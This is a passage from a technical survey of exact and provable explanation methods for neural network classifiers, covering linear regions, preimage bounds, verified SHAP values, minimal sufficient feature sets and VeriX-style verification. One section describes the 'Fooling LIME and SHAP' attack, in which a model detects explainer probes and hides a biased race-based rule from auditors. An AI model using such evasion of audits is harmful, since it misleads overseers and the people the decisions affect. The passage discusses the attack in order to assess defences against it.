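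Some of these mismatches would appear even with a perfect network. In the bottom-right quadrant, the slope of the true function in x4 is x2·e^(x2·x4)/(e − 1), which shrinks to zero as x2 does. Near the lower edge of the square, x4 is therefore relevant but has almost no slope, so a tiny error in another feature's slope can outrank it. The same happens to x1 and x3 in the bottom-left quadrant as x1 approaches 0.5. The target also jumps at the borders between quadrants, and a continuous network can only approximate a jump with a steep slope in x1 or x2. An expert who finds a surprising rank should compare the slopes before attributing the rank to poor training.

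Dethise and Canini compared the exact method with LIME and SHAP on the same network. They let LIME and SHAP each explain random points in the square for as long as the exact method had taken. The exact method produced a map with sharp borders, while the others produced scattered points. Dethise and Canini acknowledge that the outcome depends on the model, since the sampling methods get more time when the network is complex and hardly any when it is very simple. The comparison is also visual and includes no measure of accuracy.

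In a second test, they explained one point 200 times with each method and measured how far the results differed from that method's average. The exact weights never varied, while those of LIME and SHAP did. The test measures only stability, since a program that always returned the same wrong weights would also score zero. SHAP values aren't estimates of the gradient, so they can differ from the exact weights without either being wrong.

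### Models built to deceive explainers

Many of the altered inputs that LIME and SHAP use don't resemble real data. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). Their attack trains a detector to tell real inputs from altered ones. The model applies a biased rule, for example one based on race, to real inputs and a harmless rule to altered ones, so the harmless rule dominates the explanation. One of their datasets was COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants and whether they reoffended.

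A method that reads the weights directly sends no test queries for an adversarial model to detect. Dethise and Canini trained an adversarial network on COMPAS and show its validity regions in a slice over age and length of stay, and they give the weights of all 11 features for four of those regions. But they report no test of whether the weights exposed the biased rule, so the case that the method resists the attack rests more on reasoning than on evidence.

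The argument is incomplete because an exact list contains both the biased rule and the harmless one, each with its own regions, and the user has to know which regions contain real people. If real defendants occupy 1% of the volume of the analysis region, the biased rule covers 1% of the map. Counting the records in each region would help, as would drawing the analysis region tightly around the data.

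### Adding up weights across regions

For an overall measure of importance, Dethise and Canini average each feature's weight over all the validity regions, in proportion to their volumes:

total weight = (sum of volume × weight) / (sum of volumes)

The example network's four regions have equal areas, and their weights for x1 and x2 are (2, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 0). The total weights are therefore 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, whose positive and negative weights cancel. These are also the coefficients of the straight-line fit that the simplified LIME produced over the whole square. Yet x2 clearly matters, since the best rule without it, "positive if x1 is above 0.5", misclassifies 7/64 of the square, or about 11%. Averaging absolute weights would give x2 a total of 0.5.

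The cancellation occurs because adding up a feature's slope from one end of its range to the other gives the difference between the outputs at the two ends. Over a box, the total weight is therefore the average change in output when the feature goes from its minimum to its maximum, regardless of the outputs in between. In the example, the score at x2 = 1 equals the score at x2 = 0 for every x1, so the total weight of x2 is zero.

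The formula requires the volume of every polytope, and computing exact volumes is #P-hard in general. Over a box, however, a user can estimate the same total without computing any polytopes, by running the network at both ends of the feature's range for a random sample of the other features. This shortcut doesn't work for totals of absolute weights, but a user can estimate those by sampling points in the box and averaging the absolute gradients. The sampling error shrinks as the sample grows.

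Dethise and Canini used the totals to choose features for two models. One classifies applicants in a German credit dataset, and the other predicts the quality of wine, with the mean squared error as its measure. After ranking the features, they retrained each model on fewer of them:

| Features kept | Credit: features | Credit: test accuracy | Wine: features | Wine: test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
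| All | 24 | 74.0% | 11 | 0.437 |
| Top half | 12 | 68.4% | 6 | 0.500 |
| At least 10% of the largest weight | 1 | 68.0% | 5 | 0.487 |
| At least 50% of the largest weight | 1 | 68.0% | 1 | 0.635 |

They read the table as evidence that the method identifies the features behind much of the performance. The wine results partly support this, since using five of the 11 features raised the error by only 11%. The credit results don't support it, because the retrained model with 12 features did no better than a model that always answers "good", which is right about 70% of the time because 70% of the applicants are good risks. They also don't compare the chosen features with features chosen at random or by a standard method, so even the wine results don't show that exact weights are a good way to choose features.

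### Every input that gets a given output

The set of all inputs that lead to a given output is the preimage of that output. For a piecewise linear network and a class, it is a union of polytopes: take each validity region and keep the part where the class wins. In the example, the positive class consists of three pieces:

| Pattern (first unit, second unit) | Extra condition | Corners | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
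| on, on | x1 > 0.625 | (0.625, 0.375), (0.625, 0.625), (1, 1), (1, 0) | 15/64 |
| on, off | x1 + x2 > 1.25 | (0.625, 0.625), (0.25, 1), (1, 1) | 9/64 |
| off, on | x1 − x2 > 0.25 | (0.625, 0.375), (0.25, 0), (1, 0) | 9/64 |

Together they cover 33/64 of the square. The negative class happens to be a single polytope, defined within the square by x1 ≤ 0.625, x1 + x2 ≤ 1.25 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0.25.

An exact preimage shows exactly where the class occurs, but computing it requires enumerating regions, which can take a long time. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, ran an exact method by Matoba and Fleuret on a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 10 units, which assigns positions to one of four parking lots. It took about 53 minutes per lot and returned 13 polytopes on average. The implementation probably accounts for part of that time, since two layers of 10 units can produce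 at most 56 × 56 = 3,136 regions in two dimensions, and a walk between regions would need at most about 63,000 very small linear programs. But for large networks, no implementation can avoid the growth in the number of regions, so researchers have turned to provable bounds.

### Bounds from outside

An outer bound is a simpler set that contains the whole preimage. Lying in this set is a necessary condition for an input to produce the output, so any input outside it provably gets a different output.

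In *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023) build the set from linear inequalities. For a chosen direction c, they look for the minimum value m of c·x over all inputs with the given output, so that c·x ≥ m holds throughout the preimage. A MILP can find m exactly, but any smaller number also gives a valid inequality, so a lower bound that is quick to compute is enough. Their algorithm, INVPROP, computes such bounds without a linear programming solver. Most verifiers bound each unit's pre-activation using only the limits on the inputs, which hardly help here because they often span the whole input space. INVPROP also uses the condition on the output, and tightens the bounds on all layers in repeated rounds.

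Kotha and colleagues bounded the set of states from which a small control system would hit an obstacle ten steps later. Their bound had 1.46 times the volume of the true set, while the previous best method's bound had about 4,000 times the true volume and took more than twice as long to compute.

Flat cuts can only produce a convex set, so they overestimate a preimage that isn't convex. In the example, the tightest convex set around the positive class is the rectangle x1 ≥ 0.25, which covers 48/64 of the square, or 1.45 times the true area. Cutting the square in half at x2 = 0.5 and bounding each half separately reduces this to 36/64, or 1.09 times the true area. Kotha and colleagues saw the same effect in a two-input network that flags unfamiliar data. Solving the MILP exactly for 40 directions took 26 minutes and gave a ratio of 1.47, while INVPROP with the input space divided into four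 quadrants reached 1.14 in 12 seconds.

### Bounds from inside

An inner bound lies within the preimage, so it gives a sufficient condition. *PREMAP* computes both inner and outer bounds as unions of disjoint polytopes. It extends *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023), which covered only inner bounds.

The inner bound uses the fact that ReLU(a) is at least α·a for any α between 0 and 1. Replacing each undecided unit in the example network with such a line gives a linear function that never exceeds the score, so the class is positive wherever this function is positive. The best choice on the whole square is α = 1 for both units, which gives the condition x1 > 0.625 from the earlier Farkas certificate. This condition covers 24/33 of the preimage, or 73%. Splitting on the state of the second unit removes that unit's error, and using the best α for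 the other unit in each half raises the coverage to 88%. Splitting on both units makes the bound exact. For larger networks, PREMAP adjusts the values of α by gradient descent to enlarge the bound, and it splits on either units or input features. A user can stop it at any time and still have a valid bound.

Together, the two bounds can form a short explanation. In the example, "positive if x1 is above 0.625, negative if x1 is below 0.25, otherwise it depends" is true everywhere and gives a definite answer for 62.5% of the square.

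On the parking task, Zhang and colleagues obtained inner bounds that covered about 95% of the preimage with three or four polytopes, in about a second. For a controller with two hidden layers of 256 units, they needed 677 polytopes and almost ten minutes to cover 75% of the preimage for the widest range they tried. A computer can search a list that long, but it is too long for a person to read as an explanation.

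Every point in an inner bound provably gets the output, but the share of the preimage that the bound covers is estimated from random samples. For one digit image with small changes to all the pixels, a leading verifier timed out before determining whether the prediction always stayed the same. After 3 seconds, PREMAP returned two polytopes that covered an estimated 100% of the region, which suggests that the prediction is stable but doesn't prove it.

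Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) add confidence intervals for these estimates in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*. With 2,000 samples, most of the 90% intervals were less than one percentage point wide. Their version, PREMAP2, also handles larger networks. They tested it on traffic signs with a small patch of pixels that could take any values. On a convolutional network, PREMAP2 reached 90% coverage within ten minutes for 68% of the patches that needed splitting, compared with 30% for the original version.

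Users can also give some inputs more weight than others, which is useful when a region's volume doesn't reflect how often its inputs occur. In one test, a small network predicted whether a person had a high income without using the person's sex as an input, and a statistical model supplied the distribution of the other features. The network predicted high income for between 51% and 53% of women and between 67% and 69% of men. These figures are less precise than they look, because the weighting reduced the effective sample size to between 4% and 7% of the samples drawn.

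Björklund and colleagues then tried preimages as explanations of images. They let one 4 × 4 patch at a time take any pixel values and measured the share of that space in which the prediction stayed the same. They ranked a patch as more important if more of its possible contents changed the prediction. To test the ranking, they combined a traffic sign with three unrelated pictures and checked whether the important patches lay on the sign. On 20 such images they always did, but in about a fifth of the explanations no patch changed the prediction, so there was nothing to rank. Using the running time to break ties brought the results close to those of SHAP, the best of the three established methods they compared. Those methods all took at most a couple of seconds. The ranking uses sampled volumes, so it doesn't have the guarantee that the polytopes have.

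### Giving up some certainty, or changing the model

Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, accept a small share of exceptions in exchange for fewer and simpler pieces. They train decision trees on sampled inputs and take the boxes in which all the samples had the desired output. Each box then has to pass a test on n new random points, with

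n = ln(δ) / ln(R)

If less than a fraction R of a box has the desired output, the box passes with a probability of at most δ. For R = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the test needs n = 459 points. The reasoning and its limits are the same as for an anchor. If a thousand bad boxes are tested at δ = 0.01, ten of them may pass. Marzari and colleagues also accept a box without new points if it already contains n training samples, even though the tree chose the box because those samples had the same output.

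*Representation Learning for Exact Preimages* (2026) instead introduces a class of models whose preimages have a simple exact form by design, and proves that these models can approximate any continuous function. This is useful when training a new model, but it doesn't help explain an existing network.

### Guaranteed bounds on SHAP values

The same bounding techniques can also make another kind of feature weight, the SHAP value, exact. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) computes lower and upper limits that provably contain a SHAP value. The value explains a single input, but computing the limits requires bounds that hold over whole boxes of inputs.

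SHAP's averaging over orders amounts to a weighted average over the sets of other features already known, and their algorithm groups these sets into branches. In each branch, some features are known, some are unknown, and the rest are undecided. For an undecided feature, the algorithm lets the input lie anywhere between the explained value and a background value, and bound propagation limits the effect for all these mixtures at once. If a branch has settled s features, r of them as known, its share of the average is

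1 / ((s + 1)·C(s, r))

The algorithm multiplies each branch's limits by its share and adds the results to get limits on the SHAP value. If these limits are too wide, it splits a branch on another feature.

In the earlier SHAP calculation at (0.9, 0.5), x1 had an effect of 0.477 when revealed first and 0.55 when revealed after x2, so before any split, the limits on its SHAP value can be no tighter than these two numbers. Splitting on x2 puts each effect in its own branch with a share of 1/2, and both limits then equal the exact value, 0.513. For a linear model, the effect is the same in every branch, so the algorithm finishes without splitting. For a ReLU network, it can stop early once each branch lies within one linear region.

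Boetius and colleagues compared the algorithm with an optimised program that checks every set of features. On a credit dataset with about a million sets or fewer, the exhaustive program was faster, taking 9 seconds rather than 20. On larger problems it ran out of memory, while the new algorithm found exact values for up to 2^25 (about 34 million) sets in a median of 316 seconds. For a dataset with 60 features, the new algorithm narrowed the limits to within 10% of the network's output in 13 seconds but didn't reach 1% in ten minutes. Problems with more features weren't always harder. For a digit image divided into 64 squares, finding exact values took 34 seconds, because the output was constant over very many of the sets. On three datasets with fewer than 60 features, the limits never became tight.

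The values are exact only for a given choice of background data. In the experiments on tabular data, the expected scores were averages over 100 background samples, and a different hundred would give different exact values. Exact values also would not stop the attack on SHAP described above. Except when all or none of the features are known, each set in the average combines values from the explained input with values from a background sample. A deceptive model can detect these combinations and apply its harmless rule to them, however precisely the average is computed.

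## Sets of features that guarantee the output

A feature weight shows how a score responds to a change, but a loan applicant may want to know which facts in the application were enough to settle the decision. A sufficient feature set provides this. Suppose a network puts an input v in class c. A set S of features is sufficient if the network predicts c for every input x in the stated domain that agrees with v on S:

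if x_i = v_i for every feature i in S, then the class of x is c

The set of all features is always sufficient, because only v itself agrees with v on every feature. Smaller sets are more informative. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient, and minimum if no other sufficient set has fewer features. Researchers call minimal sufficient sets abductive explanations, after abduction, the search for hypotheses that would imply an observation.

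In the example network, (0.9, 0.5) is in the positive class. The Farkas certificate for x1 = 0.9 showed that the score is at least 0.55 for every x2, so {x1} is sufficient over the whole square. {x2} is not sufficient, because the score at (0.5, 0.5) is −0.25. That point also rules out the empty set, so {x1} is the only minimal set. At (0.6, 0.5), the earlier example showed that x2 could change the class despite having a weight of 0. Moving x1 to 1 also changes the class, so a sufficient set needs both features.

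### Freeing one feature at a time

The standard method, called the deletion algorithm, starts with every feature fixed at its value in v. It then goes through the features in some order, frees one, and asks a solver whether this system has a solution:

(features still fixed) and (domain) and (network) and (not class c)

If the system is infeasible, the remaining fixed features guarantee the class, and the newly freed feature stays free. If the solver finds a counterexample, the algorithm fixes that feature again. After one pass, with one query per feature, the features that are still fixed form the explanation.

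At (0.9, 0.5), freeing x1 first gives a counterexample such as (0.5, 0.5), so x1 stays fixed. Freeing x2 then gives an infeasible system, which means there is no counterexample, so x2 can be dropped and the remaining set is {x1}.

One pass always produces a minimal set. Adding features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, because every input that agrees with v on the larger set also agrees with v on the smaller one. So no subset of an insufficient set is sufficient. The algorithm kept each feature i in the final set because the other features still fixed at that point were insufficient. It only removed features after that, so the final set without i is a subset of an insufficient set and therefore insufficient. Marques-Silva points out that it is therefore enough to test removing features one at a time rather than in groups.

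This proof assumes that the solver settles every query. If a query times out, the safe choice is to keep the feature fixed. The resulting set is still sufficient but may not be minimal.

### Different orders and the smallest set

Many inputs have several minimal sets, and the order of the queries determines which one the algorithm finds. Consider an invented loan model with three features scaled from 0 to 1:

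score = 2·collateral + income + savings − 1.5

The model approves a loan when the score is above 0, and the applicant has the value 1 for all three features. If the algorithm frees collateral first, the score can't fall below 0.5, so collateral stays free. Income and savings are then both necessary, and the explanation is {income, savings}. If it frees income first and savings second, both stay free and the explanation is {collateral}. Both explanations are true and minimal, but only {collateral} is minimum.

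To find a minimum set, Ignatiev and colleagues use hitting sets. A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each. The algorithm fixes a candidate set of features and asks the solver for a counterexample. It records which features the counterexample changed, and its next candidate is a smallest hitting set for everything recorded so far. For the loan applicant, the search could go like this:

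| Round | Features fixed | Counterexample (collateral, income, savings) | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | (0, 0, 0) | all three |
| 2 | income | (0, 1, 0) | collateral, savings |
| 3 | savings | (0, 0, 1) | collateral, income |
| 4 | collateral | none exists | |

Every sufficient set must contain at least one of the changed features from each counterexample. Otherwise the counterexample would agree with the applicant on the whole set and still get a different class. So no sufficient set can be smaller than the smallest hitting set, and if a smallest hitting set is sufficient, it is also a smallest sufficient set. The search ends because each counterexample rules out the candidate that produced it, but it may take exponentially many queries, while the deletion algorithm takes one per feature.

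A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can change the class while all the others stay fixed. The loan applicant has two, {collateral, income} and {collateral, savings}. A set S is sufficient if the features outside it can't change the class, which is true exactly when S contains at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

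It follows, as Marques-Silva states in a separate result, that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some contrastive explanation. At (0.9, 0.5), the only contrastive explanation is {x1}, so x2 is irrelevant to the class there. But a feature missing from one minimal set can still be relevant. Income is missing from {collateral}, yet the applicant would lose the loan if they lost both income and collateral.

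### First results for neural networks

Ignatiev and colleagues were the first to compute these sets for neural networks, in work they presented at a conference in January 2019. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 units on 12 tabular datasets with between 9 and 32 features. They then tried to explain every row, with a limit of 30 minutes per dataset. The table gives average sizes and average seconds per explanation for five of the datasets:

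| Dataset (features) | Minimal: size | SMT | MILP | Minimum: size | SMT | MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| voting (16) | 4.56 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 3.46 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| heart-statlog (13) | 8.13 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 7.09 | 1.51 | 1.01 |
| hepatitis (19) | 11.42 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 9.39 | 4.07 | 2.89 |
| cleve (13) | 8.62 | 3.32 | 0.32 | 7.89 | timeout | 5.14 |
| backache (32) | 19.28 | 5.08 | 0.85 | timeout | timeout | timeout |

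They write that the MILP solver consistently outperformed the SMT solver, but SMT did better in their own figures for minimal sets on voting and heart-statlog. MILP's advantage is clearest on the harder datasets.

Across all 12 datasets, a minimal set contained 60.5% of the features on average. The size also varied within a dataset. On one with 14 features, some rows needed only one feature, while others needed all 14. An explanation that repeats more than half of the input is of limited help. The sets are this large partly because the guarantee also covers impossible inputs.

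Searching for minimum sets helped only a little. The search finished on nine datasets, where it reduced the average share of features in a set from about 58% to 53% but often took several times as long. Ignatiev and colleagues doubt that the smaller sets are worth the extra time.

They also explained networks that tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 1 and 3. The minimal sets contained about 64% of the 784 pixels on average, and no search for a minimum set finished within an hour. The explanations depended heavily on the order in which the algorithm tried to free the pixels. When it went from the top left corner to the bottom right, it freed the top of the image and kept the bottom. That explanation is logically correct but tells a person little about the digit. Starting with the pixels far from the centre, or with the dark pixels, gave different explanations of the same prediction.

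A sufficient set describes one network, not the subject it was trained on. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four networks separately on the voting records of members of the US Congress, then explained why each network classified the same member as a Republican. The four sets differed and contained three to five votes each. An earlier method had needed nine votes for a different kind of model, a Bayesian network classifier. The researchers suggest that neural networks may generalise better, but a small set shows only that the other votes can't change this network's answer, whether or not they should.

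### Checking anchors with a solver

The same query can test an anchor, the kind of rule that Ribeiro and colleagues find by sampling. The user replaces the fixed features with the anchor's conditions and asks the solver for an input that meets them but has a different class. For the earlier anchor "x1 is at least 0.6", the solver could return the known exception at (0.61, 0.5).

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, ran this test on boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. On five datasets, they found counterexamples to the anchors of 80.5%, 3.0%, 99.4%, 84.4% and 99.7% of instances. In one example, a model classified a pit viper as a reptile, and the anchor was "no hair, no milk, not toothed, no fins". A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it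 as an amphibian. A minimal sufficient set for the viper had six conditions, including a backbone, a tail and no legs.

An anchor counts as a failure in these percentages if it has a single exception anywhere in the feature space, even an animal that couldn't exist, so the percentages don't measure how often anchors give wrong predictions. The method allows exceptions. Even *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), which introduced anchors before the better-known paper, requires only high precision. But users may still read an anchor as a guarantee, especially as Ribeiro and colleagues describe it as a rule under which changes to the other features "do not matter".

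Counting the exceptions to an explanation is more informative than looking for one. *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, 2019) encodes a model and an anchor as one logical formula and uses a program to count its solutions. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) describes the resulting chance of a wrong prediction as significant. Such a count weights every possible input equally, so the error rate it gives can be higher or lower than the rate on real data.

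Anchors can also contradict each other. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) generated anchors for whole validation sets and looked for pairs that predict different classes but can apply to the same input. At least one of the two rules must be wrong for that input, whatever the model predicts. Such pairs were found for every dataset and all four types of model, including neural networks, and were generally less common for models with better predictions. Two sufficient sets for different classes can't apply to the same input, because the model would have to give that input both classes.

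A solver can also improve an anchor. If the anchor is sufficient but has unnecessary features, the deletion algorithm can start from the anchor and remove them. If the anchor is insufficient, the algorithm can start from all the features and try removing the anchor's features last. The resulting explanation is guaranteed and tends to keep the anchor's features.

### Limiting how far features can move

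The guarantee applies to only a small part of the input space. At (0.9, 0.5), the set {x1} covers only inputs with x1 equal to exactly 0.9, which form a line segment with zero area, so it guarantees nothing for an input with x1 = 0.91. The anchor "x1 is at least 0.6" has exceptions but covers 40% of the square. Giving each fixed feature an interval instead of a single value would cover more inputs, as the next section describes.

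The fixed features keep their values, while the free features can take any value in the domain. In an image, the free pixels can turn into pure noise or part of another picture. In a distance-restricted explanation, the set S only has to guarantee the class for inputs that agree with v on S and are within a distance ε of v. The most common choice of distance lets each free feature change by at most ε.

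If ε is 0.2 in the example, x1 ranges from 0.7 to 1 and x2 from 0.3 to 0.7. The score is at least 2·0.7 − 1.25 = 0.15, so the class stays positive even if both features move, and the empty set is sufficient. If ε is 0.3, x1 can fall to 0.6, and the score at (0.6, 0.5) is −0.05, so the explanation is {x1}.

The restriction also makes the queries easier to solve. With ε = 0.2, both pre-activations stay between 0 and 0.7, so both units are always on and the encoding needs no indicator variables. With ε = 0.3, both range from −0.2 to 0.8, so the solver must also consider the off states. Each query is an ordinary robustness question in which some features have a radius of zero, so existing verifiers can answer it.

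The explanation depends on ε, which someone has to choose, so a short explanation may simply reflect a small ε. In the example, the answer changes from "no feature has to stay fixed" to "x1 has to stay fixed" at ε = 0.275, and nothing in the network makes 0.27 a better choice than 0.28. Unless the user scales the features first, the same ε can also be a small change in one feature and a large change in another.

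The choice of radius is easier to defend when the application limits how much the inputs can change. For example, if a sensor is accurate to within 2%, that error is a natural radius. Otherwise, users can report the radius at which the explanation changes. "The class can't change until x1 moves by 0.275" is more informative than either explanation alone. A set that is sufficient for one radius is also sufficient for every smaller one, so a radius that is larger than necessary keeps the guarantee valid, though it may add features.

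### VeriX and VeriX+

VeriX, a system from 2023, computes distance-restricted explanations with a neural network verifier. For a classifier, it uses the definition above. For a network that outputs a number, it allows the output to change by at most a chosen amount δ. The developers call their explanations optimal, by which they mean minimal, not minimum. VeriX runs the deletion algorithm and mainly adds a way to choose the order. It sets each pixel to zero or inverts its brightness, measures how much the network's confidence changes, and tries to free the pixels with the least effect first.

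*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriX+, an improved version of VeriX. To rank a feature, VeriX+ lets it vary by ε while the others stay fixed and computes a guaranteed lower bound on the predicted class's score. A high bound suggests that the feature has little effect, so the algorithm tries to free it early. The order affects only which minimal set the algorithm finds, so a poor ranking can't invalidate the explanation.

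The quality of the bounds affects the ranking. At (0.9, 0.5) with ε = 0.3, varying x1 can lower the score to −0.05, while varying x2 leaves it at 0.55, so x2 should come first. Simple interval arithmetic ties the two features because it gives a bound of −0.05 for x2 as well. It computes this bound from the minimum of each unit's output, which ranges from 0.1 to 0.7 as x2 varies, but the two minimums never occur together because one output rises exactly as the other falls. Methods that track linear dependence on the inputs, such as CROWN, get the correct bound of 0.55 here.

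VeriX+ also saves time by freeing features in batches. It tries to free half of them at once and splits a batch only if the class can change. This produces the same explanation as testing one feature at a time in the same order. Two checks are enough if all the features are irrelevant, but if every feature is needed, the method takes more checks than testing them one at a time. By the recurrence that Wu and colleagues give, a handwritten digit would then take 1,295 checks instead of 784. Within each check, VeriX+ compares the predicted class with its highest-scoring rivals first, because these are the most likely to produce a counterexample and end the check early.

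The following averages are for images whose prediction could change within the radius. This was 5% of the brightness range for digits and 1% for the other images:

| Network | VeriX: pixels | VeriX: seconds | VeriX+: pixels | VeriX+: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 186.7 | 92.3 | 179.5 | 28.4 |
| Digits, convolutional | 105.7 | 439.2 | 100.8 | 42.0 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 529.4 | 614.9 | 333.6 | 149.7 |
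| Traffic signs, convolutional | 569.0 | 1,897.6 | 355.8 | 251.0 |
| CIFAR10 photographs, convolutional | 664.8 | 1,617.0 | 553.5 | 371.1 |

The new order made a large difference for traffic signs and a small one for digits. Batching saved the most time. On the convolutional digit network, it cut the average time from 399 to 46 seconds with the order unchanged. Wu and colleagues also adapted QuickXplain, an older algorithm that changes the order as it runs. Their version usually gave slightly smaller sets but took longer.

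The digit explanations are much smaller than the 64% of pixels that Ignatiev and colleagues needed, but the networks and the guarantees differ. A VeriX+ explanation guarantees the class only if each free pixel changes by at most 5%, while an explanation from Ignatiev and colleagues guarantees it for any values of the free pixels.

Each counterexample that the verifier finds is also a counterfactual, an input that differs from the original and gets another class. In the example with ε = 0.3, the failed attempt to free x1 could return (0.6, 0.5), which shows that lowering x1 from 0.9 to 0.6 would make the class negative. The user gets a counterfactual for every feature that the algorithm keeps after such a failure. The counterfactual may also change features that the algorithm freed earlier, and it need not be the closest one to the original input. Here, lowering x1 to 0.625 would be enough.

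Wu and colleagues also applied the method to transformers, including one that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Explanations had 15 tokens (words or parts of words) on average, but this average excludes reviews whose explanations had 50 tokens or more, so it doesn't describe typical reviews. VeriX+ keeps a feature fixed whenever the verifier returns "unknown", so if the verifier can't settle every query for a transformer, the explanation is still sufficient but may contain unnecessary features.

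A large explanation can be a sign that a prediction is wrong or that the input is unfamiliar. For a fully connected digit network, explanations contained 177 pixels on average for correct predictions and 399 for incorrect ones. The convolutional network's explanations were also larger for unfamiliar images, such as traffic signs, than for digits. Explanation size separated these images from digits better than the network's confidence did, but it takes far longer to compute.

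After adversarial training, which trains a network to resist small perturbations, explanations of correct predictions shrank from 177 to 128 pixels, and the share of correctly classified images that needed no fixed pixels rose from 4% to 52%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network needs to rely on fewer pixels. A simpler reading is that explanation size largely measures robustness within the chosen radius.

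They acknowledge that size is not an agreed measure of quality and that the method does not scale to large language models. Newer systems such as FaVeX and FAME are designed to reduce the computation required.

### Guarding against one particular mistake

VeriX looks for changes to any other class, but some changes are more dangerous than others, since mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign is worse than mistaking it for a no-passing sign. In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) therefore let the user name a rival class t.

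ViTaX returns features that may change, whereas VeriX returns features that must stay fixed. ViTaX ranks the features by how strongly they affect the score of t, strongest first. It then looks for the longest list from the top of this ranking whose features can all change by up to ε, with the others fixed, while the lowest possible score of the current class stays above the highest possible score of t. Adding features to the list can only widen the ranges of possible scores, so a binary search finds the longest list in about ten solver calls for 784 pixels.

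The result is a semifactual ("even if") statement that the network won't score "60 km/h" above "stop" even if these pixels change by ε. It does not guarantee that the prediction stays the same, because a third class could score higher than both.

The features outside the list form a sufficient set against the rival class t, but this set can be far from minimal. At (0.9, 0.5) with ε = 0.3 and "negative" as the rival, ViTaX would rank x1 first because its weight is 2. Changing x1 by 0.3 can flip the class, so the list is empty and the sufficient set contains both features, even though x2 could change safely.

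Wang and colleagues report that ViTaX took 12 seconds per image on a digit network, compared with 700 for VeriX, and returned 121 pixels instead of 472. ViTaX is faster, but the sizes aren't comparable, because ViTaX returns the pixels that may change and VeriX returns the pixels that must stay fixed. If 121 pixels may change, the other 663 must stay fixed, which is more than VeriX requires. Wang and colleagues treat a shorter list as better because it isolates the most sensitive features. But for a given ranking of the features, a shorter list also gives a weaker guarantee, since it allows fewer of them to change. In one of their tests, an approximate solver returned 111 pixels and an exact one returned 130, because the approximate solver could prove less.

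For deeper networks, Wang and colleagues used another solver, CP-Star, and cite a paper on probabilistic robustness analysis as its source. Those results should count as proofs for every input in the region only if the solver's bounds hold with certainty. They also say that choosing ε requires domain expertise.

The deletion algorithm can also target a single rival class t. The query then requires t to score at least as high as c, which replaces the disjunction over all rivals ("not class c") with a single linear constraint. Any set that guarantees that c beats every rival also guarantees that c beats t, so the smallest targeted set is never larger than the smallest untargeted one.

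## Widening a guarantee to boxes and polyhedra

A sufficient feature set that fixes a numerical feature at one value covers a region with no volume. If a loan explanation fixes income at 41,250 euros, it doesn't apply to an applicant who earns one euro more. Researchers have widened such explanations into boxes, which give each feature a range, and into polyhedra, whose linear constraints can each involve several features.

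### Widening one feature at a time

*Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2023) starts from a minimal sufficient set of features and replaces each feature's fixed value with a set of values. In the resulting inflated explanation, every combination of allowed values guarantees the class, and no feature's set can grow without breaking the guarantee. Features outside the minimal set can still take any value.

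The main example is a model that grades students. The final score is the project mark or 0.3·quiz + 0.6·exam + 0.1·homework, whichever is higher. All marks run from 0 to 10, and a B requires a score of at least 7 and below 9. A student with 5 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and 8 for the project gets a B. The quiz and project marks alone guarantee the B, but this explanation applies only to students with those exact two marks. The inflated explanation covers every student with a quiz mark from 0 to 6.6 and a project mark from 7 to 8.8.

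To find these ranges, the algorithm takes the features in some order. It raises a feature's upper limit in small steps, using a solver after each one to check whether any input in the wider box gets a different class. When the solver finds such an input, the algorithm undoes the last step and then extends the lower limit downwards in the same way. For a categorical feature such as colour, it tries adding one value at a time. The grade example uses steps of 0.2, so the project range stops at 8.8, although 8.9 would also be safe.

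In the example network at (0.9, 0.5), only x1 needs widening. The earlier Farkas certificate shows that the class is positive for every x2 when x1 is above 0.625. At 0.625 or below, some values of x2 make the class negative. The inflated explanation is therefore "x1 above 0.625, any x2", which covers an area of 0.375.

The step size determines how close the search gets to this limit. With steps of 0.1, it stops at 0.7. With a step of 0.3, it fails at once because 0.6 is too low, so x1 stays fixed at 0.9. With steps of 0.01, it reaches 0.63 but takes 28 queries for the lower limit alone. Izza and colleagues suggest binary search, which would need about seven.

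*Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* replaces the search with an optimisation problem. Its first method, Onestep, uses a MILP solver to find the largest x1 below 0.9 at which a counterexample exists. Here that value is 0.625, so the lower limit is set just above it. Each feature requires two such problems, one per limit. Each problem can be harder than a yes-or-no query because the solver must also prove that no closer counterexample exists.

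The order of the features still matters. The point (0.6, 0.9) is positive with a score of 0.25, and its only minimal sufficient set contains both features. If the algorithm widens x1 first, x1 ranges from just above 0.35 to 1, but x2 can then range only from 0.9 to 1, so the box has an area of 0.065. If it widens x2 first, x2 ranges from just above 0.65 to 1 and x1 from 0.6 to 1, for an area of 0.14. Both boxes are maximal, since neither can grow in any direction, but the second is more than twice as large.

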